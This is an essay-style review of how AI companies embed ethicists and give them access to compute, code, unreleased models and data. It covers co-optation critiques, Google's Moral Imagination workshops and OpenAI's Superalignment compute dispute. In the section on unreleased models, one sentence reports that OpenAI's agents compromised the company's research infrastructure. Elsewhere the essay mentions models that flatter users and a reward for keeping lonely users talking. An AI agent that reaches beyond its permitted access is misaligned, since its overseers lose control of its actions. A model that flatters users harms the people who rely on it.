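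Authority doesn't always have to come from executives. Smith and colleagues cite Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski's 2022 study of German start-ups, in which ethical practices succeeded when staff treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility. These companies drew on a German tradition of group decision-making that may have no equivalent in other countries.

### The charge against hired philosophers

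Critics who make the co-optation argument say that AI companies gain respectability by hiring philosophers. Scholars made similar complaints before the hires of 2026. Ali and colleagues cite earlier accusations that technology companies used in-house research to "tame" ethics and protect their reputations.

Outside advisers can lend respectability too. In a 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Sam Altman said OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and other people who think about technology ethics. People who hear this may trust ChatGPT's rules more, though they can't tell from the number what any of the advisers changed.

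A philosopher who joins an AI company may also no longer be free to criticise it in public. Confidentiality agreements kept people from talking to Ali and colleagues, which suggests how much outsiders can lose. If companies hire many of the philosophers who understand AI best, fewer will remain who can assess the companies independently.

Defenders answer that insiders can study models before release. A philosopher at a university has to wait until a model is released, and usually doesn't know how the company trained it. A philosopher inside the company may be able to read an early version's answers, notice that it flatters users or reasons badly about harm, and tell the people who can retrain it. Rakova and colleagues similarly argue that internal auditors have more data and can finish before a release, though outside auditors can apply pressure without fearing for their jobs.

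At Anthropic, philosophers help write the text that the company uses to train its models, which is a good answer to the claim that hired philosophers can't accomplish anything. But a philosopher could improve thousands of a model's answers and have no say in whether the company should build the model, how soon to release it or whom to sell it to. The company would still gain respectability for all of those decisions.

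Seeing a problem early also helps only if the insider can safely do something about it, as Dave could not.

### Whether placement still matters

The laboratory cases and the interviews show that good placement is often not enough. To show that placement is irrelevant, researchers would have to compare people with equal authority in different parts of a company and find that they had equal effects. None of these studies made that comparison, and several contain evidence that placement helps.

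The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when product teams consulted them early, because their suggestions could still shape the design. They had no more formal authority in those cases than in others. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams inside product or engineering divisions that learned more about upcoming products and so could choose their priorities better. Even Viseu gained some respect by working in the cleanroom, although she still could not get a training video changed.

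Authority also works badly at a distance. By Rosie Campbell's account, OpenAI's safety board found this when Microsoft released GPT-4 in India. Corporate privacy is a longer-running example. Many companies have appointed chief privacy officers to senior posts. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that technology companies nevertheless weaken privacy protection by limiting these specialists' contact with the people who design products. If he is right, senior rank did not make up for keeping the specialists away from product design.

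How much power an ethicist needs depends on what the company would have to give up to grant her request. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' study could make improvements that took few resources on their own, but needed their superiors' support to delay a release. The same probably applies to the psychologist. A desk near the engineers and a reputation for being helpful may be all she needs to rewrite a paragraph of guidance, but to hold the chatbot back for a month she needs the right to do so or the support of someone who has it. Advocates of embedding are mostly thinking of requests like the rewrite, while sceptics are mostly thinking of requests like the delay.

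The sceptics' claim can also become impossible to disprove. If an embedded ethicist changes a product, a sceptic can always say that she must have had power. To avoid this, researchers would need to record, before the work begins, who sets an ethicist's pay, what she can spend, whether she can delay a release, and to whom she can appeal. They could then compare people with similar powers inside and outside engineering teams.

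## How humanities-trained researchers and engineers work together

An ethicist who can delay a release still has to explain what she wants changed in terms engineers can act on, and understand their answer. The four views differ on how well this is likely to work. Advocates of embedding expect people who work side by side to learn each other's language. Defenders of a separate team worry that anyone who learns the engineers' language will also pick up their assumptions. Those who would make ethics part of every engineer's job hope to reduce the need for translation. Sceptics suspect that engineers often understand an objection and ignore it because they can.

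Engineers rarely raise ethical questions themselves. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Erin Cech, who found that engineers' concern for public welfare declines during their training. It also cites a 2019 study of engineering laboratories that called ethics a "rare bird". Engineers there talked openly about technical problems but hardly ever raised ethical ones unprompted. When researchers prompted them, the engineers often deferred to managers or the law.

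### The Moral Imagination workshops at Google

Between 2019 and 2025, ethics staff at Google ran more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people from product and research teams. Lange and colleagues, who developed the workshops, reviewed the records to learn why engineers engaged with some sessions and dismissed others.

The method draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people deliberate by rehearsing possible actions in their imagination. The facilitators wanted engineers to notice that they saw a decision from only one position, and to imagine how it looked from others. They also hoped each team would come to see ethical questions as part of its job.

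Teams volunteered for the workshops. Before each one, the facilitators talked with whoever had requested it, often a team lead or product manager, to learn about the project and the relations within the team and to agree on the workshop's purpose. They then wrote a scenario, a story set in a future where the ethical effects of the team's own technology are hard to ignore.

The workshop took one or two days. Participants first acted out the scenario, each playing a role such as a user, a regulator, a member of an affected community or a person trying to misuse the technology. They then discussed which values were at stake, whose interests the technology affected, what they were responsible for and what they didn't know. When participants had an intuition but no word for it, the facilitators offered a concept such as autonomy or dignity.

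Finally, the team wrote "Responsibility Objectives", each a commitment to a particular investigation, design change or review. It could add these directly to its existing planning documents, such as its list of goals for the coming months or a product's requirements.

At the hypothetical chatbot company, one engineer might play the man who has lost his job, and another might play his sister, whom he hasn't called. The team's objective might be to measure, before the next release, how often the chatbot suggests that a user contact someone like her.

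The facilitators visited these teams but did not join them, because Lange and colleagues think long placements may be impractical in a company. A visitor has only hours to persuade a team to listen, while an embedded ethicist has months, though the team may also stop listening in that time.

### Why engineers engage or switch off

Lange and colleagues explain the results through epistemic trust, the degree to which engineers consider an ethics intervention, its facilitators and its content credible and worth engaging with. In their model, a well-designed workshop builds this trust, which makes people willing to speak and to reconsider their views, and that willingness leads to better reasoning and to action afterwards.

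They divide epistemic trust into five dimensions. Relevance means engineers can connect the discussion with decisions in their own project. Inclusivity means junior and non-technical people speak and the group explores disagreements. A team has agency when its members treat ethical questions as theirs to answer. Authority is the credibility of the facilitators and of the ideas they bring. Alignment means engineers see ethical reflection as supporting their work, not obstructing it.

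The study lists 24 failure modes, or ways trust breaks down. Twenty each fall under a single dimension, and the other four occur where two dimensions conflict.

When engineers find a workshop irrelevant, the cause is usually poor preparation. Judging by interviews, a workshop's success depended most on whether its scenario was written for the particular team. The further into the future the facilitators set the scenario, the more social effects they could include, but the less the engineers recognised their daily decisions in it.

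The early workshops aimed for philosophical precision, and words like "deontology" (the theory that some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences) made engineers feel excluded. When facilitators talked at length about the history of ideas, participants sat back and listened as if at a lecture. Participants who had already taken corporate ethics training or a philosophy course often doubted that any of it applied to their work. The facilitators switched to plain language.

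People who saw ethics as an obstacle had often just been through compulsory training or an ethics review and found the advice impossible to apply. So a central review team that gives impractical advice can make engineers less willing to listen to other ethicists, including those on their own team.

Some participants discussed an ethical problem willingly but then handed it to someone else, with remarks like "legal would need to weigh in". Lange and colleagues count this as a failure of agency. Sometimes, though, the engineer will be right to hand it over, because a company shouldn't leave a legal question to whoever is writing the code. The facilitators' remedy was to ask what the team itself could control, which didn't require deciding whether the engineer was right.

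Working well together evidently did not guarantee that team members felt free to disagree. Harmonious teams sometimes agreed too quickly and deliberated less deeply, particularly where disagreeing carried social or professional risk. The teams whose members felt most comfortable speaking their minds later produced the most elaborate ethical frameworks and shared them with neighbouring teams.

Teams close to a launch, which had the least time left to make changes, tended to postpone the workshop unless a member pointed out the consequences of an ethical failure.

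### A technical error and a talkative manager

Halfway through one workshop, the lead facilitator said something wrong about the architecture of the team's complex networked system. The experienced engineers exchanged glances, and several visibly withdrew. A second facilitator, who knew the technology better, acknowledged the mistake and explained why her colleague's ethical point still applied to the system as it actually worked. The engineers joined in again, and the session went on to identify risks that came from the system's technical dependencies.

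The facilitator's ethical point was sound, but the engineers stopped listening when they heard the error. Their reaction was somewhat reasonable, because they couldn't easily judge the facilitator's ethics but could check the technical claims, and someone who has misunderstood a system may well have misunderstood its dangers. In other workshops, a facilitator proposed a solution based on a superficial reading of machine-learning ideas that the field had abandoned years earlier, and not every session recovered.

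In another workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions the team had already made. He addressed the facilitators while his junior colleagues stayed mostly silent, and he posted his thoughts in the shared chat during time set aside for individual reflection. The facilitators changed the next exercise so that everyone wrote an answer before anyone spoke. They invited junior members by name to contribute and gently interrupted the manager when he began speaking for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what he had said.

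Calling on quiet people doesn't always work. In some other sessions it produced only short, reluctant replies. Lange and colleagues also don't report whether the manager changed any decisions. Still, the facilitators could interrupt him because he wasn't their boss. An ethicist embedded in his team would have found that much harder, as would the junior engineers outside the session.

### What lasted after the workshops

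When teams wrote their objectives into planning documents, Lange and colleagues found signs of continued attention to them in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically left little evidence of a lasting effect.

The difference is plausible, because engineers look at their planning documents every week and seldom look at workshop notes. But teams that agreed to write objectives down may have cared more to begin with. Written objectives are also easier to find afterwards. If a general discussion made an engineer more careful about which data she used, nobody would have known where to look for the effect.

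Planning documents also stop being useful when the plan is dropped. Soon after one workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the project's scope, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. The team had also made a company-wide presentation, which interested neighbouring teams, and an internal website, which people kept using to discuss the ethics of that kind of product.

The study has serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. All the teams volunteered and worked at one company, and the facilitators were studying their own work. Nobody formally measured outcomes or systematically checked whether teams carried out their objectives. Lange observed ten workshops without taking part and interviewed some participants, which provides a partial check on the facilitators' memories. The reliance on volunteers weakens the evidence for the successes more than the evidence for the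 failures. Even teams that had asked for a workshop became defensive, and teams ordered to attend would probably be worse.

Another problem with the model is that it lists participants putting the workshop's results into their project documents as a sign of alignment, but this is also the kind of follow-through that trust is supposed to cause. Until someone measures trust separately, for example with a survey before the objectives are written, epistemic trust is more useful as a checklist for planning a workshop than as an explanation of why one worked.

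### Different meanings for the same word

Engineers and ethicists use many of the same words, so they can misunderstand each other without noticing. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) asked 23 practitioners from 17 companies how they worked on fairness with colleagues in other jobs. They interviewed 17 people, then held five workshops where people from different companies compared experiences. Most participants in this small study were data scientists, designers and product managers, so the divisions it describes are between people who already work in technology. Divisions between engineers and philosophers are probably wider.

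Staff who built models tended to assess fairness from the models' outputs. Designers and product managers knew more about what worried users but couldn't always turn those worries into tests. One participant realised that some colleagues had never heard of representational harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out.

Even two people who both want to measure fairness with a number may choose different measures. Suppose the invented chatbot has a detector that flags users at risk of suicide, and that 2% of its male users and 1% of its female users are at risk. A perfect detector would flag exactly those people. Because it would make no errors, it would satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal error rates for both groups. But it would fail demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of each group. An engineer could call the detector fair while a colleague called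 it unfair, and both would be right by their own definition. The psychologist might mean something by "fair" that neither measure captures, such as whether people who confide in the chatbot feel watched.

The practitioners put a lot of effort into what Deng and colleagues call bridging. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained each fairness measure through a realistic situation. One designer sketched the connections between people's ideas as they talked. The designer said colleagues began to cooperate once they understood one another's goals.

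Even among people who share a purpose, agreeing to "protect privacy" doesn't settle how to treat data that identifies someone. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking, a field in which almost everyone wants to end exploitation. One of them helped to create a chatbot for people who might be victims. It has a quick-exit button and no user accounts, because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. Its designers saw any data that could identify a user as a danger. An investigator who gathered intelligence from the dark web saw identifying data as the way to find victims, and thought privacy should give way where people were being exploited.

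Funders can create the same confusion. The US government paid for two large research programmes in medical AI on condition that they included ethics work. Researchers later interviewed 17 participants, including ethicists, computer scientists and an official at the funding agency. The funder had asked for "ethically sourced" data, but according to one ethicist, nobody knew what that meant. Participants from medicine, law and computing also disagreed about what counted as ethical conduct. Some thought the main duty was to protect patients' privacy, while others pointed out that withholding data could also do harm.

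### Who decides what the work covers

People who disagree about what "ethics" means will probably also disagree about who should handle it. In the US programmes, some data scientists thought that removing bias from an algorithm was the ethics work. The ethicists also wanted to ask who had a say in how the data were collected, how well the data represented the population and what effects the system might have later. When ethics staff tried to join discussions about tools that affected privacy, the data-collection team felt the ethics staff were intruding. Ethics staff held office hours for anyone who wanted advice, but most visitors came with technical questions.

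The funder had required embedded ethics without saying what it should include, so the ethicists joined each project without an agreed task, and often without the authority to define one. In some projects, the funder also treated ethics teams as interchangeable, replacing those whose plans had scored badly with teams from unsuccessful bids. The new teams had to take on goals set by others and work with colleagues who hadn't chosen to work with them. Trust was especially low in these projects.

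Advocates of embedding can fairly object that this wasn't real embedding, because the replacement teams had no chance to agree terms with the engineers at the start, which McLennan and colleagues recommend. But if a funder that explicitly asked for embedding got this result, a company could easily get it too when it moves an ethicist from one product to another.

The practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that nobody had required to address fairness, so they attached it to something that was already compulsory. One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams find racial bias, but the company had rejected it several times. The company did require every team to complete a privacy questionnaire before launching a product, so the data scientist allied with the privacy team and added some fairness questions to the form. People from other teams then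 got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking. It works even on engineers who don't particularly trust ethics staff, which is a reason to doubt Lange and colleagues' claim that responsible innovation needs such trust. But compulsory questions don't guarantee thoughtful answers, and some templates at the organisation studied in 2023 were only half completed. The data scientist also worried that the arrangement wouldn't last, and wanted leaders to fund fairness work properly.

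Another form of piggybacking was to give engineers a numerical score. One product manager scored model features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to any without a fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores", the manager said. Others used the tactic but doubted that a score could represent fairness well. An engineer may raise the score without addressing the harm it represents, and an ethicist who has persuaded everyone to care about the score will find it hard to object.

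### Who gets the credit

Helping people work across disciplines takes time. Deng and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning engineer who wrote an introductory guide to fairness in her spare time because coworkers kept asking her the same questions. Her company, a small consultancy, made it standard reading for new employees. Keeping such guides up to date could take several major revisions in a week, and managers usually overlooked this work.

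Most of the participants' organisations left fairness work out of annual reviews, so it fell to the few people who cared about it. Colleagues also expected it to be quick. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that and found the answer. The engineer who wrote the guide felt uncomfortable, as a woman of colour, lecturing colleagues on why fairness mattered.

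Ethicists in the US programmes had formal posts and funding, but they lost credit in another way. Their grants listed the work they had to deliver, which did not include urgent problems. One team stopped work on its own study to write a privacy statement because the programme was about to release the data. Embedding is meant to provide this kind of timely help, but the team had to take the hours from the work it had promised the funder.

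Both studies relied mostly on people who cared about ethics or fairness, so they may exaggerate how much of the ethics work engineers left to those people. Even so, a company that judges an embedded ethicist by her reports encourages her to write reports instead of working with engineers. Responsibility Objectives help a little because they put ethics work in the same documents as the other work the team expects credit for.

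### How much engineering an ethicist needs to know

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the idea of interactional expertise, which means knowing enough of a field's language to discuss its work with specialists without being able to do that work. Their standard example is Collins himself, who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists but could not do their mathematics or run their experiments. In an online test, a physicist questioned Collins and a specialist and had to say which was which. *Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) reports that Collins was chosen as the physicist slightly more often than the specialist.

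An ethicist can be useful with less technical expertise than Collins had. Michael Gorman, a psychologist, and James Groves, an engineer, jointly supervised a student in materials science. Gorman thought his own expertise was well below Collins's, but he knew enough to discuss which experiments the student should do. All three liked hiking, so Groves described the world's great health problems as distant mountains and the student's project as a bridge across a stream on the way to one. This let them discuss how the work might help with a problem like heart disease without expecting a master's thesis to solve it.

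Gorman and colleagues compare such arrangements to trading zones, the historian Peter Galison's term for places where groups with different outlooks exchange things before they share a language. Just as traders in a port can do business with a few hundred common words, engineers and ethicists can cooperate on a test or a design without first agreeing about what ethics is. But each side has to get something from the exchange, including the engineers who spend time explaining their code.

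Doing some of the technical work can help. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, spent three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver on one of Erik Fisher's STIR placements. Some of the scientists feared that she had come to dig up dirt, and she couldn't understand their jargon even with Google. They urged her to learn a standard technique for copying DNA. She became good enough that her teacher photographed one of her results as an example for others, and she later taught the technique to a student from another laboratory. The scientists added her name and picture to the list on the door and began leaving articles on her desk with notes about how the research related to society.

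Conley learned the tedious skill of copying DNA, though the scientists didn't need her to do it. This showed them that she took their work seriously, and they became more willing to take hers seriously. An ethicist at an AI company might do the same by writing and running an evaluation, if she has access to the model. She would also have to keep learning, because engineers may already have abandoned the methods she mastered two years ago, as the facilitator with outdated ideas about machine learning discovered.

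### The parts engineers give humanists to play

Engineers often assign a humanist a role before she has said anything. Conley's hosts took her for an ethics expert, just as Cornell had made Ana Viseu its "ethics coordinator". In a 2015 paper that Lange and colleagues discuss, a group of social scientists led by Andrew Balmer described several such roles from their work with synthetic biologists in Britain. These roles include the critic, who says what is wrong with a project; the forecaster, who predicts how it will turn out; and the voice of the public.

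Each of these roles gives the humanist a place on the team but limits what she can do there. Engineers can listen to her forecast and then go on designing the system themselves. If they treat her as a representative of the public, they may feel less need to consult the public, even though the public didn't choose her and she may know no more about users in distress than they do. If she is the critic, they can say she has had her chance to object. In each role, she raises concerns and the engineers decide what to do about them, so ethics remains her job rather than part of theirs.

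Balmer's group wanted humanists to produce knowledge jointly with scientists, but found this hard to achieve. *Five Rules of Thumb for Post-ELSI Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert and Marris, 2016) recommends experimenting together, taking risks, reflecting together on the collaboration, being good neighbours and talking openly about goals the two sides don't share. The Google workshops provide some support for the last of these. Differences between the facilitators' aims and the team's were manageable when they came up at the intake talk, but caused trouble throughout the workshop when they stayed hidden.

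### The cost of fluency

Technical fluency helps an ethicist escape these roles, because engineers are more likely to treat her as a colleague, but it can also lead her to accept their view of the problem. At Google, facilitators with strong technical backgrounds won respect easily but sometimes adopted the engineers' framing without questioning it. Other facilitators challenged the framing and lost credibility. *From Affect to Action* (Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein, 2020) describes the same choice in laboratories, where embedded researchers tend to become either hostile outsiders or co-opted insiders.

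The psychologist at the chatbot company could easily change in this way. In her first month, an engineer tells her that the model gets a higher reward when people keep talking, and she asks why anyone would want a lonely man to talk to a machine for longer. By the end of the year, she understands how the reward works and has persuaded the team to give her own examples more weight in training. Her requests are much more practical now, but she no longer asks why the team rewards longer conversations.

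Collins's test illustrates the danger, although he didn't design it to. To pass, he had to answer as a physicist would, but an ethicist whose answers were indistinguishable from an engineer's would have nothing to add.

Fluency needn't always have this effect. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed someone with academic training who built tools for police and border agencies and knew the technology well enough to question the categories behind it. This person pointed out that if an agency gives priority only to women and children, a man can never count as highly vulnerable. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that experience of several professions made such assumptions easier to see. But the agencies made little use of the alternative model this person developed, so the criticism had little effect.

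Smolka and colleagues recommend that embedded researchers pay attention to moments of unease, when a colleague takes for granted something the researcher finds strange. The researcher can then decide whether to point out the difference, emphasise it or play it down. The psychologist's surprise at the reward for long conversations was one such moment. The advice is sensible, but it requires her to keep being surprised, and daily contact with engineers makes that less likely.

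The Google facilitators tried to solve the problem by winning credibility first and using it later, which one of them called "earning the right to push back". In a workshop, they had to use that credibility the same afternoon, whereas an embedded ethicist can always find a reason to wait for a better moment.

Dividing the work between two people may be more promising than relying on one embedded ethicist. In the workshop with the technical error, one facilitator made the ethical point and the other had enough technical knowledge to save it. A company could embed someone who speaks the engineers' language and have a colleague from outside the team regularly ask about things the embedded person no longer finds strange. The company would have to pay two salaries, and the engineers would have to be willing to let the outsider in. None of these studies compared such a pair with a single embedded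 ethicist.

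## Access to computing power, code, models and data

Suppose the psychologist at the invented chatbot company suspects that the newest version ends conversations with distressed users too early. She could run a few hundred test conversations with it, compare its answers with the previous version's, look up what changed in training, and check whether real users are having the same problem. Each step needs something that another team controls. Without access, she can only tell an engineer about her suspicion and hope he has time to investigate.

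Advocates of embedding expect a researcher on an engineering team to get access automatically, since she works on the team's models and shares its budget. A separate team has to negotiate for access or have its own resources. Engineers already have most of the access they need, which favours making ethics and safety work part of their jobs. Sceptics who doubt that placement matters would ask who can refuse a request for access, whichever team it comes from.

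### Computing power

The amount of compute needed to study a model varies widely. Asking a finished model a few hundred questions takes little, while retraining it ten times with different guidance to learn which wording works best takes far more. Research on controlling future models may involve training several large ones. Companies ration compute because any chip a researcher uses could be used to serve customers or train the next product.

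In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. He uses a simple formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a team that loses 90% of its compute makes about 35% as much progress, and would need six to seven times as many people to make up the loss. The formula describes research that makes models more capable. Safety research that involves training models may behave similarly, but a philosopher drafting guidance loses much less when compute is short.

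### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-known dispute over compute for safety research concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. The company said that, over four years, the team would get a fifth (20%) of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's work was to find out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an experienced safety researcher.

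The promise was ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

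The team got its compute from the same quarterly budget as OpenAI's other researchers. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20%. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

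The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then had more trouble getting compute because it had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for it. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

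Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Goldman (2024), he ended by telling OpenAI's staff he was counting on them to change the company's culture. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other research groups. Fortune reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, was among the safety researchers who had left the company by August.

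Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and described an approach to safety with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That summer OpenAI told US senators that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. The claim that the 20% was never meant for one team is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the compute together. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the commitment.

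daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%. Kahn's sources were anonymous, because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. But Leike complained of the shortage under his own name. It is reasonably certain that the team was short of compute, and less certain that OpenAI broke its promise, because a share of 1% or 2% in the first year fits the most generous reading of the pledge. The company closed the team before the fourth year could settle the matter.

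Superalignment had its own management, a famous leader and a publicly promised budget, so formally it was close to what defenders of separate teams recommend. But the executives who had promised the budget could refuse each request, and nobody else could overrule them. An embedded team might have avoided some of the requests by using compute already set aside for a product. A product manager, though, has little reason to give compute to research on models that won't exist for years.

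### What companies have disclosed since

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the share is a poor measure of its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

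Anthropic's figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because Anthropic measured a share of its research compute in one week, while OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of total matters. It describes an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research, and most of the rest for serving customers. The company could truthfully report the other research as 4% of all its compute or 6% of its research compute.

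Dean and Larsen want companies to log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish each purpose's share of computing about every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results, and the company would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as having little effect on capabilities. Under their rules, work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. This would prevent a company from relabelling product development as safety. But it would probably hide much of what embedded staff do, since examples that teach a chatbot to comfort people well also make it a better product.

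OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, but it measures something different. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the extra computing power used by new monitoring that the company introduced when it paused some training. The monitoring may prevent accidents, but researchers can't use that computing power to study their own questions.

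A company that gave safety researchers more compute would have to take it from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. In one version of the model, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers early on reduces it to 51%. Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge extra compute produces, so these percentages rest on Gan's assumptions and are less useful than the comparison of the two sources.

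### The codebase

A company's code contains the exact rules for training a model, including which behavior is rewarded, which tests the engineers run and which filters they apply. The psychologist learned from an engineer that the chatbot gets a higher reward when people keep talking. If she had been able to read the training code, she might have found this herself in her first week. To add her tests to those that run on every new version, she would need to change the code or submit a change for an engineer to approve.

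The company's security staff and the team that maintains the code usually decide who can see it. They have reasons to be careful, because a competitor could copy the training methods and a careless edit could ruin an expensive run, though the second risk doesn't apply to someone who only wants to read the code. Permission to read may be of little use to someone who can't understand the code, and even engineers need help with that. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, 42% said they used Claude every day to understand code (Anthropic, 2025).

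### Internal and unreleased models

Researchers need to use a model before its release if they want to influence what is released. They may also need earlier versions, to learn which stage of training introduced a fault, or versions without the usual safeguards. Product and research managers can generally grant this access, but access to the most capable models increasingly depends on security rules.

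In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. Over the next two and a half weeks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most training experiments on Astra, its newest class of model, were meant to test safety and security improvements. So a company can quickly redirect a large share of its best model's compute to safety when it wants to, though the total compute for Astra had also fallen sharply.

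On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra fell by a further 59% in a week. But compute for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, apparently because researchers moved their work to models they could still use.

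A researcher testing a general training method can often switch to another model, but someone studying whether Astra flatters unhappy people can't, because the answer for an older model may be different. Such restrictions may therefore inconvenience an engineer for a week but stop an ethicist's project completely. OpenAI had a good reason for them, and nothing in its account suggests that it aimed them at safety staff. A company could reduce the problem by clearing a few ethics researchers for the secure environment in advance.

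Outsiders may sometimes get better access than employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. An evaluator with a written agreement can point to what the company promised her, while a philosopher employed by the company may have to ask for each permission separately.

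### Training data

Researchers need training data to find out whose writing a model learned from, what the filters removed and whether private information got through. The people who assemble the data control access to it, often with the company's lawyers. They may keep it secret because the mixture is commercially valuable, because it contains personal information, or because a list of sources could help someone sue over copyright.

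The amount of data is another obstacle, since nobody can read much of the internet, but a sample is enough for many questions. The psychologist wanted to know whether a filter was deleting threads in which strangers talk someone out of despair. An engineer could send her 300 randomly chosen pages that the filter had removed, and she could sort them in a day or two without knowing anything else about the data. She would need to know that the filter exists and persuade someone to take the sample before training begins.

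Post-training datasets are much smaller, and humanities-trained researchers sometimes write part of them, so these researchers are more likely to see the data. They may see only the examples they wrote, though. To understand why a model doesn't follow her guidance, the psychologist might need to find the other examples that train it to do the opposite.

### Usage data and Clio

Researchers need usage data to learn how people use a model, because test conversations don't show this. The data includes confessions, medical questions and business secrets that most users don't expect a social scientist to read, so companies limit access to it, usually through privacy and security staff. Some business customers also have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so researchers can't study them.

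In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, noting for example what the user wanted to do, and the system groups conversations with similar summaries. Claude then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out details that could identify anyone. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations and arranges the rest into broader categories. A social scientist can then browse from "health" to a group about coping with insomnia and see how common such conversations are, but not what any one person wrote.

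This matters for the skill barrier as well as for privacy, because a researcher studying society can explore patterns in a very large number of conversations without writing her own code to classify them. She can also find uses that a test written in advance would miss because nobody thought to look for them.

The protection also limits what researchers can learn. A rule that removes small groups of conversations may also remove evidence of a rare but serious problem. A researcher who finds a puzzling group can't check it by reading the conversations, so she depends on Claude to have summarised and sorted them correctly. A count of conversations about loneliness also doesn't show what happened to the people afterwards.

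Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps by asking users directly. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to Claude usage through its privacy-preserving system. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks in the next year, but they were also the most optimistic about its effect on their work. Anthropic could not have learned this from usage records alone. The company has also built a tool that conducts interviews automatically and, with participants' consent, released the data from 1,250 interviews so that outside researchers could study it too.

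Outside researchers get only what the company decides to release. A sociologist at a university can reanalyse the released interviews, but she can't use Anthropic's Clio tool to study a new question. A sociologist on Anthropic's staff may be able to. This access is a practical reason to work inside a company, separate from any influence over its engineers.

### Whether coding agents lower the skill barrier

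Until recently, a philosopher who had permission to use a model but couldn't program still needed an engineer to run her experiments. Coding agents, which write and run code from instructions in ordinary language, might change that.

Anthropic's study of its own staff gives some support to the idea. The study combined a survey, 53 interviews and an analysis of 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Many used it for tasks outside their specialism. One back-end engineer used it to build a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers.

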